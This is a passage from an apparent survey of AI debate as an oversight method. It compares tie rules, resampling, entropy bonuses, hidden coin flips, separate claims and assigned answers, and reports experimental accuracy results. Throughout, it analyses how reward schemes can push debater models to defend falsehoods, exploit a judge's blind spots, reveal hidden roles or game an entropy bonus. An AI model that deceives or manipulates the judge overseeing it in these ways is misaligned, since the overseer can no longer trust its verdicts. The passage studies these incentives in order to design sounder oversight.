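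A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the pressure on debater 1 falls. Suppose exactly one of the two answers is correct. Debater 2's objection convinces the judge 90% of the time if debater 1's answer is wrong and 30% if it is correct. The judge knows these rates and correctly combines them with its prior trust in debater 1. The probabilities it reports are then turned into rewards using p1 − p2.

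| Prior trust in debater 1's answer | Trust after a convincing objection | How much more debater 1 earns with a true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 86% | 0.15 |
| 99% | 97% | 0.03 |

The judge weighs the evidence properly in all of these rows, yet the reward for honesty still shrinks to a twenty-fifth of its former size. It disappears only when the trust is complete, so Demski's suggestion that nothing would keep the debaters honest is a little too strong. A judge should trust debater 1 less if it starts to lie, but a judge with 95% trust sides with debater 1 even after a convincing objection. According to its own verdicts, debater 1 would be right every time, so the judge would need some other source of information to find out that anything had changed.

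Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, disagreed that the first AI should win the debate about the sum. In his replies to Demski, he said that a debater who justifies its claims should beat one who neither justifies its own nor challenges the other's. He also described the rules OpenAI was using at the end of 2019, under which a dispute about a smaller claim starts a shorter debate, and the judge decides the whole matter on that claim alone. The two AIs would have to keep halving the list, as in the example of the primes, until the judge could add the last two numbers without trusting whoever answered first. This is a good answer for sums, but it relies on instructions about how to debate. Kosoy's formula uses only the judge's honest probabilities, and an honest judge would take the order of the answers into account.

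Kosoy pointed out that a milder form of the problem can arise without a fixed order. If both debaters nearly always answer well, the judge may get used to giving high ratings and stop examining the arguments. She thought debates with assigned yes and no sides avoid this problem, because the judge has no advance reason to favour either side.

### Hiding who answered first

Demski suggested letting the debaters answer in turn without telling the judge who went first. Debater 2 still sees debater 1's answer and is still penalized for copying it. The judge may know that one answer is probably true and the other a plausible falsehood, but not which is which. This restores the 50% row of the table, and Demski thought it mostly solved his problem.

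It works only while the order stays secret, and the debater who went first has an incentive to reveal it. Demski imagined debater 1 arguing that its opponent's answer looks as if it was chosen to be close to an answer already given. If the judge finds this persuasive, it should count the argument as evidence. A true answer could look like that too, so such arguments may be weak. But a record of what went on inside the debaters would settle the matter, because debater 1 could use it to show that its opponent had read debater 1's answer before choosing.

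Developers may want the debaters to have such records. Irving and colleagues proposed giving each debater access to the other's activations, the internal values its network computes at each step, because this would make deliberate lies easy to discover. This access would also reveal who answered first. A developer would have to choose between giving the access and hiding the order, or find a way to share only part of the record. Kosoy's solution was to hide the roles from the arguing debaters as well, using a secret coin flip and a separate pair of AIs to argue.

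### The case for draws

Vojtěch Kovařík, in the discussion under Demski's post, preferred to let debater 2 repeat debater 1's answer and to count this as a draw. He granted that the training signal would be weaker but thought the equilibria might be better. The table of debater 2's rewards supports his view. With d = 0, debater 2's best reply to T is T, so neither debater defends a falsehood. Its best reply to F is also T, so it still opposes a wrong first answer. However, the model loses practice in arguing about right answers, including practice in exposing a convincing lie.

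Demski later moved towards this view. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* he proposed letting debater 2 concede immediately, because requiring it to give its own answer might force it to lie when debater 1 had answered very well. He expected this to make debates very short. He didn't think it would slow training much, since debater 2 would still gain by challenging a poor answer, but he acknowledged that early concessions leave less data from the later stages of a debate.

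Kovařík argued against penalizing both debaters for a tie in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020). He imagined a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater would mention the flaw if confusion led to a draw, but would keep quiet if confusion made both sides lose. A draw worth 0 to each side keeps their interests fully opposed, whereas a shared penalty gives them a common interest in avoiding difficult points.

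Kovařík also suggested having both debaters answer at the same time, so that the order of the answers can't bias the judge. Demski replied that this only brings back the problem of identical answers. Demski's tie rule can't safely solve that problem here, because if ties go to debater 1, debater 1 wants to match its opponent and debater 2 wants to differ, so both have to be unpredictable. With d = 1, in equilibrium, debater 1 answers T only 60% of the time and F the other 40%, while debater 2 does the reverse. Even at d = 0.3, debater 1 gives the false answer in one debate out of six. The tie rule thus corrupts both answers, rather than only the second as it does when the debaters take turns.

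When the debaters answer simultaneously and identical answers count as a draw, both answer T. Demski at first assumed they would still give different answers, because neither can win with identical ones. In the exchange with Shah under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he accepted that a draw is better than losing with a worse answer, but doubted that the worse answer would reliably lose. If every argument has some convincing reply, true or not, whoever speaks last wins a debate between T and F. Each side then wins half the time, F scores 0 on average, and a debater has no particular reason to prefer the truth. Shah replied that some honest arguments have no convincing false reply. If that is so in 20% of debates and the rest are even contests, then with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, F scores −0.2 on average against T. Honesty is then the better choice when identical answers draw, but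 a penalty of more than 0.2 for copying would again give debater 2 a reason to lie.

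## Forcing disagreement by resampling, a hidden coin or separate questions

The discussion under Demski's post produced three ways to make the debaters disagree without penalizing one of them for copying. Rohin Shah suggested throwing away pairs of identical answers. Vanessa Kosoy suggested a coin flip that the judge cannot see. Demski passed on a third idea from the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, which was to let the two sides defend answers to different questions. All three are sketches in comments, without experiments.

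### Throwing away identical answers

Rejection sampling means drawing at random, discarding whatever fails a test, and drawing again. Here the test is whether the two answers differ, and Shah thought a person or an automated model could apply it. The rewards stay at p1 − p2 and p2 − p1.

Suppose the model answers F 99% of the time and T 1% of the time. Two answers then differ about 2% of the time, and the developer keeps only those pairs. In each kept pair, the debater that answered T earns 0.2 and the one that answered F loses 0.2. T therefore makes up half of the answers in the kept pairs, compared with 1% of the model's answers overall.

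With q as the probability of answering T, the gradient over all pairs was 0.2q(1 − q). Identical pairs add nothing to it, so dividing by the share of pairs that differ, 2q(1 − q), gives the gradient over the kept pairs alone:

0.2q(1 − q) ÷ 2q(1 − q) = 0.1,

whatever the value of q.

| Probability q of answering T | Pairs drawn for each pair kept | Gradient over kept pairs | Gradient over all pairs |
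|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 5.6 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.050 |

With this constant push, q rises from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 46 units of time instead of 540. Each unit requires more draws, though, and the model has to write the same total number of answers as before. But fewer debates are needed, because a developer can compare two answers before anyone argues about them, and 49 pairs out of 50 never reach the judge. This saves a lot of work if the judge is a person.

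The answers themselves can still be expensive. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a developer who keeps sampling until there is at least one success and one failure needs

1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

samples on average, where p is the probability of success. That is 100 samples at p = 0.01 and 1,000 at p = 0.001. If the model reasons at length before each answer, a hundred answers may cost more than the debate they lead to.

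Shah thought that if almost all the answers are the same, training is probably finished. Demski disagreed, because a model can give a wrong answer just as consistently.

### A new question or the same one

After discarding a pair, the developer can move on to another question or draw new answers to the same one. Demski objected to moving on because the model then learns nothing about questions where the debaters agree. A question with q = 0.5 produces a usable pair 25 times as often as one with q = 0.01, so training would concentrate on questions the model is undecided about. He preferred resampling the same question, though he expected this to take many draws.

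Developers who train language models on checkable tasks routinely move on to another question when all the sampled answers to one earn the same reward. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for language models, drops every question on which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and continues sampling until the batch is full. The system reached the same performance faster with this filter. *ReToolSQL* (2026) uses the method to train a model to write database queries. It draws twelve times as many questions as it needs, generates 16 attempts at each, and keeps the questions on which the attempts earn different rewards. *LightningRL* (2026) also discards questions on which the rewards are nearly equal. Without this filter, its training was slower, levelled off at a lower level and eventually collapsed.

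These results are good evidence that filtering helps training, but they come from tasks where a program could check the answers. If all the attempts at a database query are right, the developer loses little by skipping it. In a debate, the skipped question may be one the model is confidently wrong about, and nobody would know. *LightningRL* also requires at least one correct answer in each group it keeps, a condition that a developer cannot apply without knowing the answers.

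The procedure in *Learning from Self-Debate* does not replace the responses it discards, which keeps the extra computation modest.

### Weighting the kept pairs

Shah also suggested importance sampling. The developer draws from a distribution that produces more disagreement, then multiplies each result by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the new distribution. The weighted average estimates what ordinary sampling would have given.

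For a developer who draws only differing pairs, that weight is 2q(1 − q), or 0.0198 at q = 0.01. It shrinks the gradient from 0.1 to 0.002, the same as without resampling. Importance sampling therefore makes the gradient estimate more reliable but no larger. In an ordinary batch of 500 pairs, about ten differ, but the number could easily be seven or thirteen, and the gradient varies with it. With importance sampling, all 500 pairs differ, so the gradient is the same small value every time.

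The developer has to leave out the weights to get the strong push. On any one question, this changes the size of the gradient but not its direction, because the discarded pairs contributed nothing. It also makes questions on which the model nearly always gives one answer count for more relative to the others. That seems acceptable if the aim is to correct a false answer the model has settled on, although it gives just as much extra emphasis to questions the model already gets right.

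*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) uses a different weight, again for tasks with checkable answers. It selects equal numbers of right and wrong responses, then multiplies the gradient by one over the estimated share of right responses. In the example with T and F, a weight of 1/q would turn the gradient into 0.2(1 − q). This is 0.198 when the model nearly always answers F and 0.002 when it nearly always answers T, so the gradient is large only when the model needs correcting. But the developer must know which answer is right to calculate the weight, and a debate provides only the judge's ratings.

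Demski agreed that some version of importance sampling would probably work, but it does not remove his worry about exploration. In the earlier example with three answers, the model answered F 98% of the time, N 1.9% and T 0.1%. About 95% of the differing pairs then set F against N, and only 5% set F against T. The push towards F is still more than forty times the push towards T. If training follows the gradient continuously, T's probability falls to about a seventh of its starting value before it recovers, and resampling only reduces the number of updates this takes.

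### What the debaters learn from the kept pairs

Resampling gives debaters no incentive to choose a falsehood. In the kept pairs, the debater who answers T always earns more than the one who answers F, so the model learns to choose T. This is an advantage over Demski's tie rule, under which debater 2 could earn more by answering F.

However, every kept debate has one debater committed to the worse answer, and that debater still gets a higher reward for making it sound better. If it raises the judge's rating of F from 0.6 to 0.7, its reward rises from −0.2 to −0.1. The model therefore gets as much practice at defending worse answers as better ones, even when it answers T 99% of the time, because the filter selects the exceptions. A developer who wants the model to stay good at exposing lies may accept this, because that training needs a debater who lies. But then the claim that no debater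 is rewarded for lying applies only to the choice of answer.

### Paying for variety

Shah's simplest suggestion was an entropy bonus, to be reduced as training continues. Entropy measures how spread out the model's answers are. With two answers it is

H = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

which is 0.69 when the answers are equally likely and only 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%. The developer adds β × H to the reward, where β sets the strength of the bonus.

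The gradient in the two-answer example then becomes

q(1 − q)(0.2 − βθ),

where θ = ln(q/(1 − q)) is the model's preference for T. At q = 0.01, θ is about −4.6. A bonus of strength 0.1 therefore raises the gradient from 0.002 to 0.0065, and q takes about 210 units of time to reach 0.5 instead of 540. A bonus of strength 1 raises the gradient to about 0.048, but the model then settles at answering T only 55% of the time. For this reason the developer should start with a strong bonus and gradually weaken it.

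The bonus deals with the three-answer example better than resampling does. At a strength of 0.1 it changes the pushes as follows.

| Answer | Probability | Push without the bonus | Push with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 98% | +0.0091 | +0.0011 |
| N | 1.9% | −0.0093 | −0.0020 |
| T | 0.1% | +0.0002 | +0.0009 |

The push towards T is now more than four times as strong, and the push towards F exceeds it by much less than before. The model still learns to avoid N, but doing so no longer nearly eliminates T.

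Demski's objection that a network can learn to ignore injected noise applies less to an entropy bonus, because the bonus rewards the model for varying its answers. But a language model's entropy is normally calculated over texts, so the model can collect the bonus by giving the same answer in many wordings. To prevent this, the developer has to group the texts by answer, which again requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same.

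### A coin the judge cannot see

Kosoy was mainly trying to stop the judge from favoring one answer in advance. Her scheme extends Demski's idea of hiding who answered first, and it uses four AIs:

1. A coin flip makes either A1 or A2 the proponent and the other the opponent. Both of them see the result, but the judge, B1 and B2 do not.
2. A1 and A2 each give an answer and take no further part.
3. B1 and B2 debate the two answers.
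4. The judge gives A1's answer the probability p1 and A2's answer the probability p2.
5. The proponent receives the probability of its own answer, and the opponent receives minus that same probability.
6. B1 receives p1 − p2, and B2 receives p2 − p1.

If A1 answers T and A2 answers F, with the usual ratings of 0.8 and 0.6, the four rewards are as follows.

| | A1 is the proponent | A2 is the proponent |
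|---|---|---|
| A1, who answers T | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| A2, who answers F | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| B1, who argues for T | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| B2, who argues for F | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Averaged over the coin flip, A1 receives 0.1 and A2 receives −0.1, half of what Kosoy's original formula would give them. But they know the result of the flip when they answer, so the two roles give them different incentives.

The coin alone does not make the two answers differ. The proponent does best by giving the answer that the judge will rate highest, but the opponent's reward does not depend on the rating of its own answer. If A1 is the proponent and answers T, and the judge rates each answer independently, A2 receives −0.8 whether it answers T, F or N. The opponent then gets no training signal, and the proponent learns as it would with no opponent.

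The opponent's choice matters only if a rival answer helps to lower the proponent's rating. This can happen through the judge's own reasoning. A judge who knows that T and F cannot both be true might scale ratings of 0.8 and 0.6 down to 0.57 and 0.43. If A1 answers T, the opponent loses 0.57 by answering F, but 0.8 by copying T or by answering N, whose low rating leaves T's unchanged. Offering the plausible falsehood is 0.23 better for the opponent than either alternative, so Kosoy's scheme rewards lying in this case, even though it doesn't penalize copying.

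The argument between B1 and B2 can have a similar effect. If both answers are T, B1 and B2 receive zero whatever they say, so they have no reason to attack. If the answers differ, B2 gains by attacking T. The opponent can therefore start an attack by giving a different answer. If the attack lowers T's rating from 0.8 to 0.7, the opponent gains 0.1, even if its own answer is N and B2 cannot successfully defend it. When the proponent is wrong, the correct answer will often hurt the proponent most, so the opponent also has a reason to correct mistakes. But A1 and A2 answer in the same round, so the opponent has to guess what the mistake will be.

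The scheme also needs a judge who rates the answers separately. If the two probabilities must sum to one, T gets 0.50 against a copy of itself, 0.57 against F and 0.89 against N. The opponent then does best by copying T, so the disagreement disappears.

Kosoy's case for an unbiased judge is stronger. The coin is fair, so before the debate the judge has no reason to trust A1 more than A2. She proposed that B1 and B2 should be able to inspect each other's internals but not those of A1 and A2, because inspecting those would reveal the roles. This keeps the roles secret but leaves the choice of answers uninspected. She said only that the judge "ostensibly" remains unbiased, and the roles could still become known in other ways. If all four AIs are copies of one network, for example, B1 may be able to work out how A2 would answer in each role.

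### Opposition without a reward

An opponent whose reward never changes can still be useful, because a developer can instruct it to disagree. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models this way in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. The same model gives an answer, argues against it in a separate context, then judges the objection and answers again. The training rewarded both answers and the judgment but never the objection, so the model could not learn to make its objections milder.

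They call trivial agreement, in which the objector concedes, the characteristic failure of a model that opposes itself. They instruct the objector to dispute an answer even if it seems correct, and they don't show it the right answer, so it can't tell when conceding would be safe. They also exclude questions that the untrained model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. This is similar to moving on to a new question in Shah's proposal, except that the developer selects the questions before training.

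The trained models gave up correct answers when challenged less often than models trained only to answer well. Averaged over eleven strong challengers, the difference was 25 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 36 for Gemma-2 9B. When Abbasloo and Cheng removed the content of the objections, along with the part of the reward that depended on it, the models lost roughly half to two thirds of the improvement. The results show that useful disagreement does not need a reward for disagreeing, but the rewards were based on known correct answers. If they were based only on a judge's probabilities, a convincing but false objection could mislead the judge as well as the model.

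### Defending unrelated claims

Garrabrant's proposal avoids identical answers by giving the two sides different questions. In Demski's version, which he warned might be simpler than the original, somebody samples two claims that may be unrelated. There are four roles and two teams.

| | Defends the claim | Criticizes the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Claim A | Team 1 | Team 2 |
| Claim B | Team 2 | Team 1 |

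The judge decides which team did better. This structure comes from rules that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues published in *Writeup* in February 2020, after experiments with human debaters at OpenAI. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other defended a wrong one. In the early, loosely structured debates, the dishonest debater often took control by framing the problem misleadingly and then making claims that were individually true. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack this case than when they presented their own. The researchers also worried that debaters might gain an advantage from speaking first or last, or from attacking rather than defending.

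So they made the rules symmetric. Both debaters submit an argument at the same time, making two to four claims in at most 250 characters. Each then submits objections to the other's argument, and concedes or contests the objections to its own. The debate then narrows to one contested objection, under the rule that Christiano described to Demski. The two debaters still took opposite sides of one question, but Garrabrant realized that the same procedure could compare any two claims.

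If the judge gives the claims probabilities pA and pB, Team 1 can receive pA − pB and Team 2 can receive pB − pA. If the claims end at 0.8 and 0.6, Team 1's reward is 0.2. It would be 0.3 if Team 1 had defended claim A well enough to raise it to 0.9, or 0.6 if it had instead criticized claim B well enough to lower it to 0.2. Teams are therefore rewarded for both skills in every debate, which was not true of p1 − p2 when the debaters gave the same answer. The symmetry also cancels some of the judge's biases. For example, if the judge takes 0.2 off every criticized claim, the difference between the two claims stays the same.

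But a team can be lucky with its claim. If claim A is obviously true and claim B obviously false, Team 1 might receive about 0.7 however well anyone argues. A learning algorithm can correct for this luck by comparing several debates about the same two claims. This works when the judge assigns probabilities, because they still vary a little with the quality of the arguments. If the judge only names a winner, Team 1 wins every time, and the training signal disappears again.

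A team given a false claim also has to defend it, so sampling claims at random would again require some teams to lie. Claims that the defender can make true avoid this, and they also provide a way to use a model that has learned only to defend and criticize claims. Demski's example, again from Garrabrant, is the claim that the model will convince the user that the best answer to a question about tomorrow's weather is the first one mentioned in its defense. The defender can make this claim true without lying by mentioning the best answer first, and the user then reads off that answer.

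If developers also train on such claims, the defender again chooses its own answer. With the usual ratings, defending T earns the defender 0.2 more than defending F, whatever the other team is defending, and the gradient on the choice is 0.2q(1 − q) as before. Separate questions therefore keep the arguments informative but do not make a model abandon a false answer it has settled on any faster. Kosoy also doubted that separate questions would keep the judge from getting used to good answers.

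There was also a dispute about what such a claim means. Under the February 2020 rules, a question means whatever its author would have said it meant when writing it. Someone who asks "Should I eat whatever the AI recommends?" cannot say beforehand whether the question is about potatoes, so a participant in the discussion of the report doubted that the method would always work under those rules.

Demski thought separate questions exposed difficulties that are easy to miss in the usual debate. If both debaters are asked about large-scale irrigation, one might discuss fluid mechanics and the other who should benefit from public money. The judge may find it hard to tell whether these answers differ, whether they exclude each other, or which is better. If the debaters defend unrelated claims instead, the judge can ignore whether the claims differ or exclude each other and only has to compare how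 convincing the two sides are.

Shah agreed that the case for debate's safety requires only two evenly matched players with a reason to find each other's flaws, not a shared question. But he thought answers to the same question are meaningfully easier to compare, though perhaps still hard. When both answers address one question, the judge has only one subject to learn, and a fact that counts against F often counts in favor of T. With unrelated claims, the judge has to assess two subjects in the same time, and a probability of 0.7 has to mean the same thing in both.

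## Assigning each debater an answer in advance

The simplest way to make two debaters disagree is to randomly assign one a true answer and the other a false one. In this setup, called an assigned-answer debate, the developer doesn't need a tie rule, resampling or a test of whether the two answers match.

Under Demski's tie rule, a judge could learn to distrust whoever answered second. Random assignment prevents this because each debater is assigned the true answer half the time, so a judge who knows the procedure has no reason to favor either one before hearing the arguments. Every debate also sets T against F, so it can produce a training signal even if the model would almost always choose F itself. However, the signal trains only the model's arguments, since the model never picks an answer.

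The judge may still have an opinion about the answers. Michael and colleagues largely avoided this by asking about fictional stories that the judges had not read, and in 91% of their debates the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%. Carro and colleagues wanted judges with opinions, so in one test they told Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. After the debates, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Both changes were small and in the direction of what the judge already believed.

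### Rewards from one confidence figure

Exactly one of the two answers is correct, so the judge's probabilities can sum to one. A single number p, the judge's confidence in debater A's answer, then determines both rewards. Researchers have used three formulas:

- **Linear**, which Arnesen and colleagues chose for their trained debaters: A receives p and B receives 1 − p.
- **Logarithmic**, which Michael and colleagues used to score human debaters: A receives log₂(p) and B receives log₂(1 − p).
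- **Log-odds**, which Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used to train debaters based on the language model Claude 2: A receives ln(p/(1 − p)) and B receives minus that amount.

The linear reward is Kosoy's formula on a different scale, because p1 − p2 equals 2p − 1 when the two probabilities sum to one. The three formulas give the following rewards to A and B.

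| Judge's confidence in A | Linear | Logarithmic | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50, 0.50 | −1.00, −1.00 | 0, 0 |
| 75% | 0.75, 0.25 | −0.42, −2.00 | +1.10, −1.10 |
| 90% | 0.90, 0.10 | −0.15, −3.32 | +2.20, −2.20 |

The linear rewards always sum to 1, and the log-odds rewards always sum to 0. The logarithmic rewards sum to −2 when the judge is at 50%, −2.42 at 75% and −3.47 at 90%, so they give the debaters a shared interest in keeping the judge undecided. Suppose a piece of evidence is equally likely to move the judge from 50% to 90% for either side. Under the linear and log-odds rewards, each debater's expected reward is the same whether or not the evidence is raised. Under the logarithmic reward, each expects −1.74 if it is raised and −1 if it is not, so both prefer to leave it out.

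The logarithmic reward also makes a losing debater cautious. Suppose the judge assigns 25% to B's answer, and B could try an argument that is equally likely to raise that to 50% or lower it to 5%. The average is 27.5%, so under the linear reward B does better on average by trying it. Under the logarithmic reward, the average is −2.66, which is worse than the −2 B gets at 25%.

A logarithm makes more sense in the judge's own score. Michael and colleagues scored the judge by

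log₂(p*) − 0.05t,

where p* is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. A judge who is really 75% sure expects −0.81 from reporting 75% and −0.94 from reporting 90%, before the charge for length, so an honest report pays best. With a linear score, the same judge would expect 0.625 from an honest report and 0.75 from claiming certainty. Debaters are not reporting their beliefs, so this argument doesn't apply to them. They also paid no charge for length, because a debater who expected to lose might have argued badly just to finish sooner. These scores only ranked people on leaderboards. A developer who trained models on the logarithmic reward would have more reason to worry about debaters avoiding decisive evidence.

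Arnesen and colleagues compared all three formulas in training. Their debater was a version of Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta. At each of its turns it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the judge's confidence at the end of the debate gave each speech a reward. Training then pushed the model to prefer the first speech to the second with probability

σ(γ(r0 − r1)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

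Here r0 and r1 are the two rewards, and γ scales the difference between them. With the linear reward and the paper's value of γ = 7, if two speeches lead to confidences of 75% and 65%, the target is σ(0.7), or about 67%. Both speeches defend the same answer, so the luck of being assigned an easy or hard answer cancels out.

After one round of training, the model with the linear reward won 58% of debates against the log-odds model and 59% against the logarithmic model. The log-odds and logarithmic models won 71% and 67% of debates, respectively, against a model trained only on which speech did better. Discarding the judge's confidence therefore lowered win rates more than choosing the second-best formula did. These win rates don't measure how much the models helped the judge.

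### The experiments with hidden stories

The best-known studies of assigned answers use QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about short stories. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and short quotations that software has checked against the text. The researchers pair the right answer with the wrong answer that earlier readers found most tempting. For comparison, a judge with the same limited access hears from a single adviser, whom the researchers assign the right answer half the time.

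*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters of the earlier study with language models. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each speech and a second model pick the most persuasive, instead of training the models to debate. Without any help, human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly and AI judges 48%.

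| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 76% | 54% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Trained Llama3-8B | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | 77% | 68% |

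A single adviser who must argue for the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline for debate. Arnesen and colleagues showed this by strengthening the baseline in steps. The judge's accuracy rose from 68% to 72% when they averaged its verdicts on two separate advisers, one for each answer. It reached 75% when the judge read both advisers together, and 77% in a debate, where each side could respond to the other. Most of the gain came from hearing a case for both answers. Debates with a single round of speeches, in which nobody could reply, were judged just as accurately as debates with two. Irving and colleagues had expected debate to help mainly through refutation, but refutation added very little in these debates.

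The results for persuasiveness are more encouraging. When Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive, arguing for the true answer became a bigger advantage and the judge's accuracy rose, but it fell when they made single advisers more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as debaters improved with training, but found no clear gain from training single advisers. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while the trained advisers quoted less and repeated themselves. Radhakrishnan also reported a gain in accuracy, from 73.1% to 77.7%, but trained the judge at the same time and found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy.

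Debate looks more effective on tasks where the debaters can quote from a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that more skilled debaters clearly raised judge accuracy on these tasks but had much less effect on others. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still uses a hidden story, and has the debaters swap sides because some answers are easier to defend. Carro and colleagues replaced the hidden text with a gap in expertise, which is closer to the situation debate is meant for. In their study, people's accuracy rose after a debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after they talked to a single adviser, but that change could easily be due to chance.

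### Measuring the advantage of the truth

All of these studies report judge accuracy. Sudhir and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods, and propose the *agent score difference*. This is the average log score of an AI arguing for the true answer minus that of one arguing for the false answer. It is their logarithmic formula from earlier, log pT − log pF. A positive value means an AI scores higher by arguing for the true answer.

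They illustrate the problem with a method they call OpenTrust, in which an AI picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer on more than 90% of a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, so the judge would be right just as often. But the AI would get the same reward for arguing for a false answer. The agent score difference is log 1 − log 1 = 0, which correctly shows that the method gives no incentive to be truthful.

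The agent score difference also makes it easier to compare debate with a single adviser. A judge's accuracy with one adviser depends on how often the adviser lies, which the experimenter sets. The measure compares the score the adviser would get for telling the truth with the score it would get for lying, so nobody has to guess how often future models will lie.

The two measures are closer when identical debaters speak simultaneously. The judge reads the same transcript whichever copy holds the true answer, so pF is 1 − pT and the agent score difference is the judge's log-odds on the truth. That difference can still conflict with the percentage of correct verdicts. Suppose the judge gives the true answer 0.6 in six out of ten debates and 0.1 in the other four. The judge is right 60% of the time, but the agent score difference averages about −0.64. The linear reward also favors the false answer,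 averaging 0.4 for the debater with the true answer and 0.6 for its opponent. Training on these verdicts would therefore favor falsehood on average.

A milder version of this appears in the human data. Judges who spoke with a single human adviser were right 74% of the time, but their average score under Michael and colleagues' formula was −1.24. A judge who reported 50% at the start would have scored −1. The penalty for length explains up to about 0.2 of the difference, so even without it the judges' reports would have scored no better than a report of 50%. After human debates, the average score was −0.89.

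A weakness of both measures is that they depend on how well a model can lie on request. The researchers tell a model to argue truthfully or falsely and record its reward. If current models lie poorly, the truth will appear to have a larger advantage than it would against a model that had learned to lie well.

### Learning to argue without choosing

Assigning answers abandons the principle that no debater is forced to lie. In self-play, half of the model's speeches defend a false answer, however good the model becomes.

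After Samuel Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a listener objected to assigned answers and preferred something like peer review, in which authors defend what they believe and reviewers look for problems without arguing for claims they think false. Bowman, a co-author of the study with human debaters, replied that peer review works because people can usually trust that an author believes the claim. He said developers shouldn't assume this about a language model, so he thought a criminal trial was a closer comparison, since everyone's motives there are somewhat suspect. He agreed that there was probably room to move towards the listener's idea.

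Michael and colleagues give a further reason to train strong liars. If the dishonest side is weak, perhaps because earlier training made the model honest, the honest side never learns to answer the best false arguments, which a more capable model may find later. In their experiments, judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 advised them dishonestly but only 60% of the time when a person did, which suggests that GPT-4 was a weak liar. This is a good reason to include liars in training, but it leaves open whether a model with that much practice at lying will be honest outside the debate.

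Another objection is that the truth-telling equilibrium Irving and colleagues hoped for cannot exist with assigned answers, because the debater who holds F cannot switch to T. Its best strategy is to defend F as convincingly as it can, even by exploiting a blind spot in the judge. Bowman expected careful judges to learn to avoid most fallacies after falling for them a few times, but said debate would fail if some blind spots could not be trained away. The rewards do not encourage true answers either, because under the linear reward a model playing both sides averages 0.5 whether the judge ends up right or wrong.

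One reply, which the 2018 digit experiment already relied on, is that assigned debates show which answer a model would learn to choose if it could. Arnesen and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they let an early version of their debater choose its side, it chose the correct one 66% of the time. On the questions where it chose wrongly, the judge still favoured the correct answer in 65.7% of debates. A reward based on those verdicts would push the model towards the correct answer on about two thirds of its mistakes and reinforce the wrong answer on the rest.

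In the intermediate version that Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024, only one debater gets the answer it would have chosen. When that debater was wrong, judges noticed far more often than when a single adviser had chosen a wrong answer, but they were somewhat less accurate when the debater was right. Michael and colleagues also see assignment as temporary. They used it to ensure that one debater had the right answer, so that they could test whether judges would find it, but they want future debaters to produce their own answers. Once both debaters can choose, however, they can also agree, which brings back the problem that assignment removed.

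### Questions with more than two answers

Assigning answers in advance requires two candidate answers, which in these experiments came from multiple-choice tests with a known answer key. QuALITY lists four options for each question, so the researchers dropped two. Kenton and colleagues (2024) paired the right option with a random wrong one, which is likely to be easier to refute than the most tempting wrong option.

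A developer who doesn't know the right answer cannot guarantee that the pair includes it. If the answers are F and N, the judge may report 86% for F, as in the earlier example, and the debater defending F earns 0.86 for a falsehood. Bowman wanted judges to stay at 50% unless one side had made a complete case, even if one side had clearly argued better. A judge who did this would give both debaters the same reward here, but the training signal would be weaker.

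Longer lists of options make errors more likely. In a knockout tournament with four options, the true answer must win two debates. If the judge is right 84% of the time in each, it wins both about 71% of the time. With sixteen options it must win four, and its chance drops to about 50%. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since most wrong options are less tempting than the best wrong one. Radhakrishnan considered letting the judge read an argument for each of QuALITY's four options. He guessed that accuracy would be lower than with two options, but that debate would do better relative to some of the alternatives.

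Many tasks, such as writing a proof or a program, come with no list of possible answers. Bowman expected debates about open-ended questions to give debaters more freedom over which version of a claim to defend. A developer can turn any proposed answer into a question with two sides by asking whether it is correct. One side is then always right, even if nobody knows which, but somebody still has to propose the answer. The training runs of 2026 used this method, with a proposer and a critic. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the judge decides only whether the proposer's original answer is correct. Elasky and colleagues tested the same arrangement on code and logic problems and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

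## Google DeepMind's training runs with a proposer and a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported results from training a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems. Only the proposer gives an answer, so the two debaters cannot give the same one.

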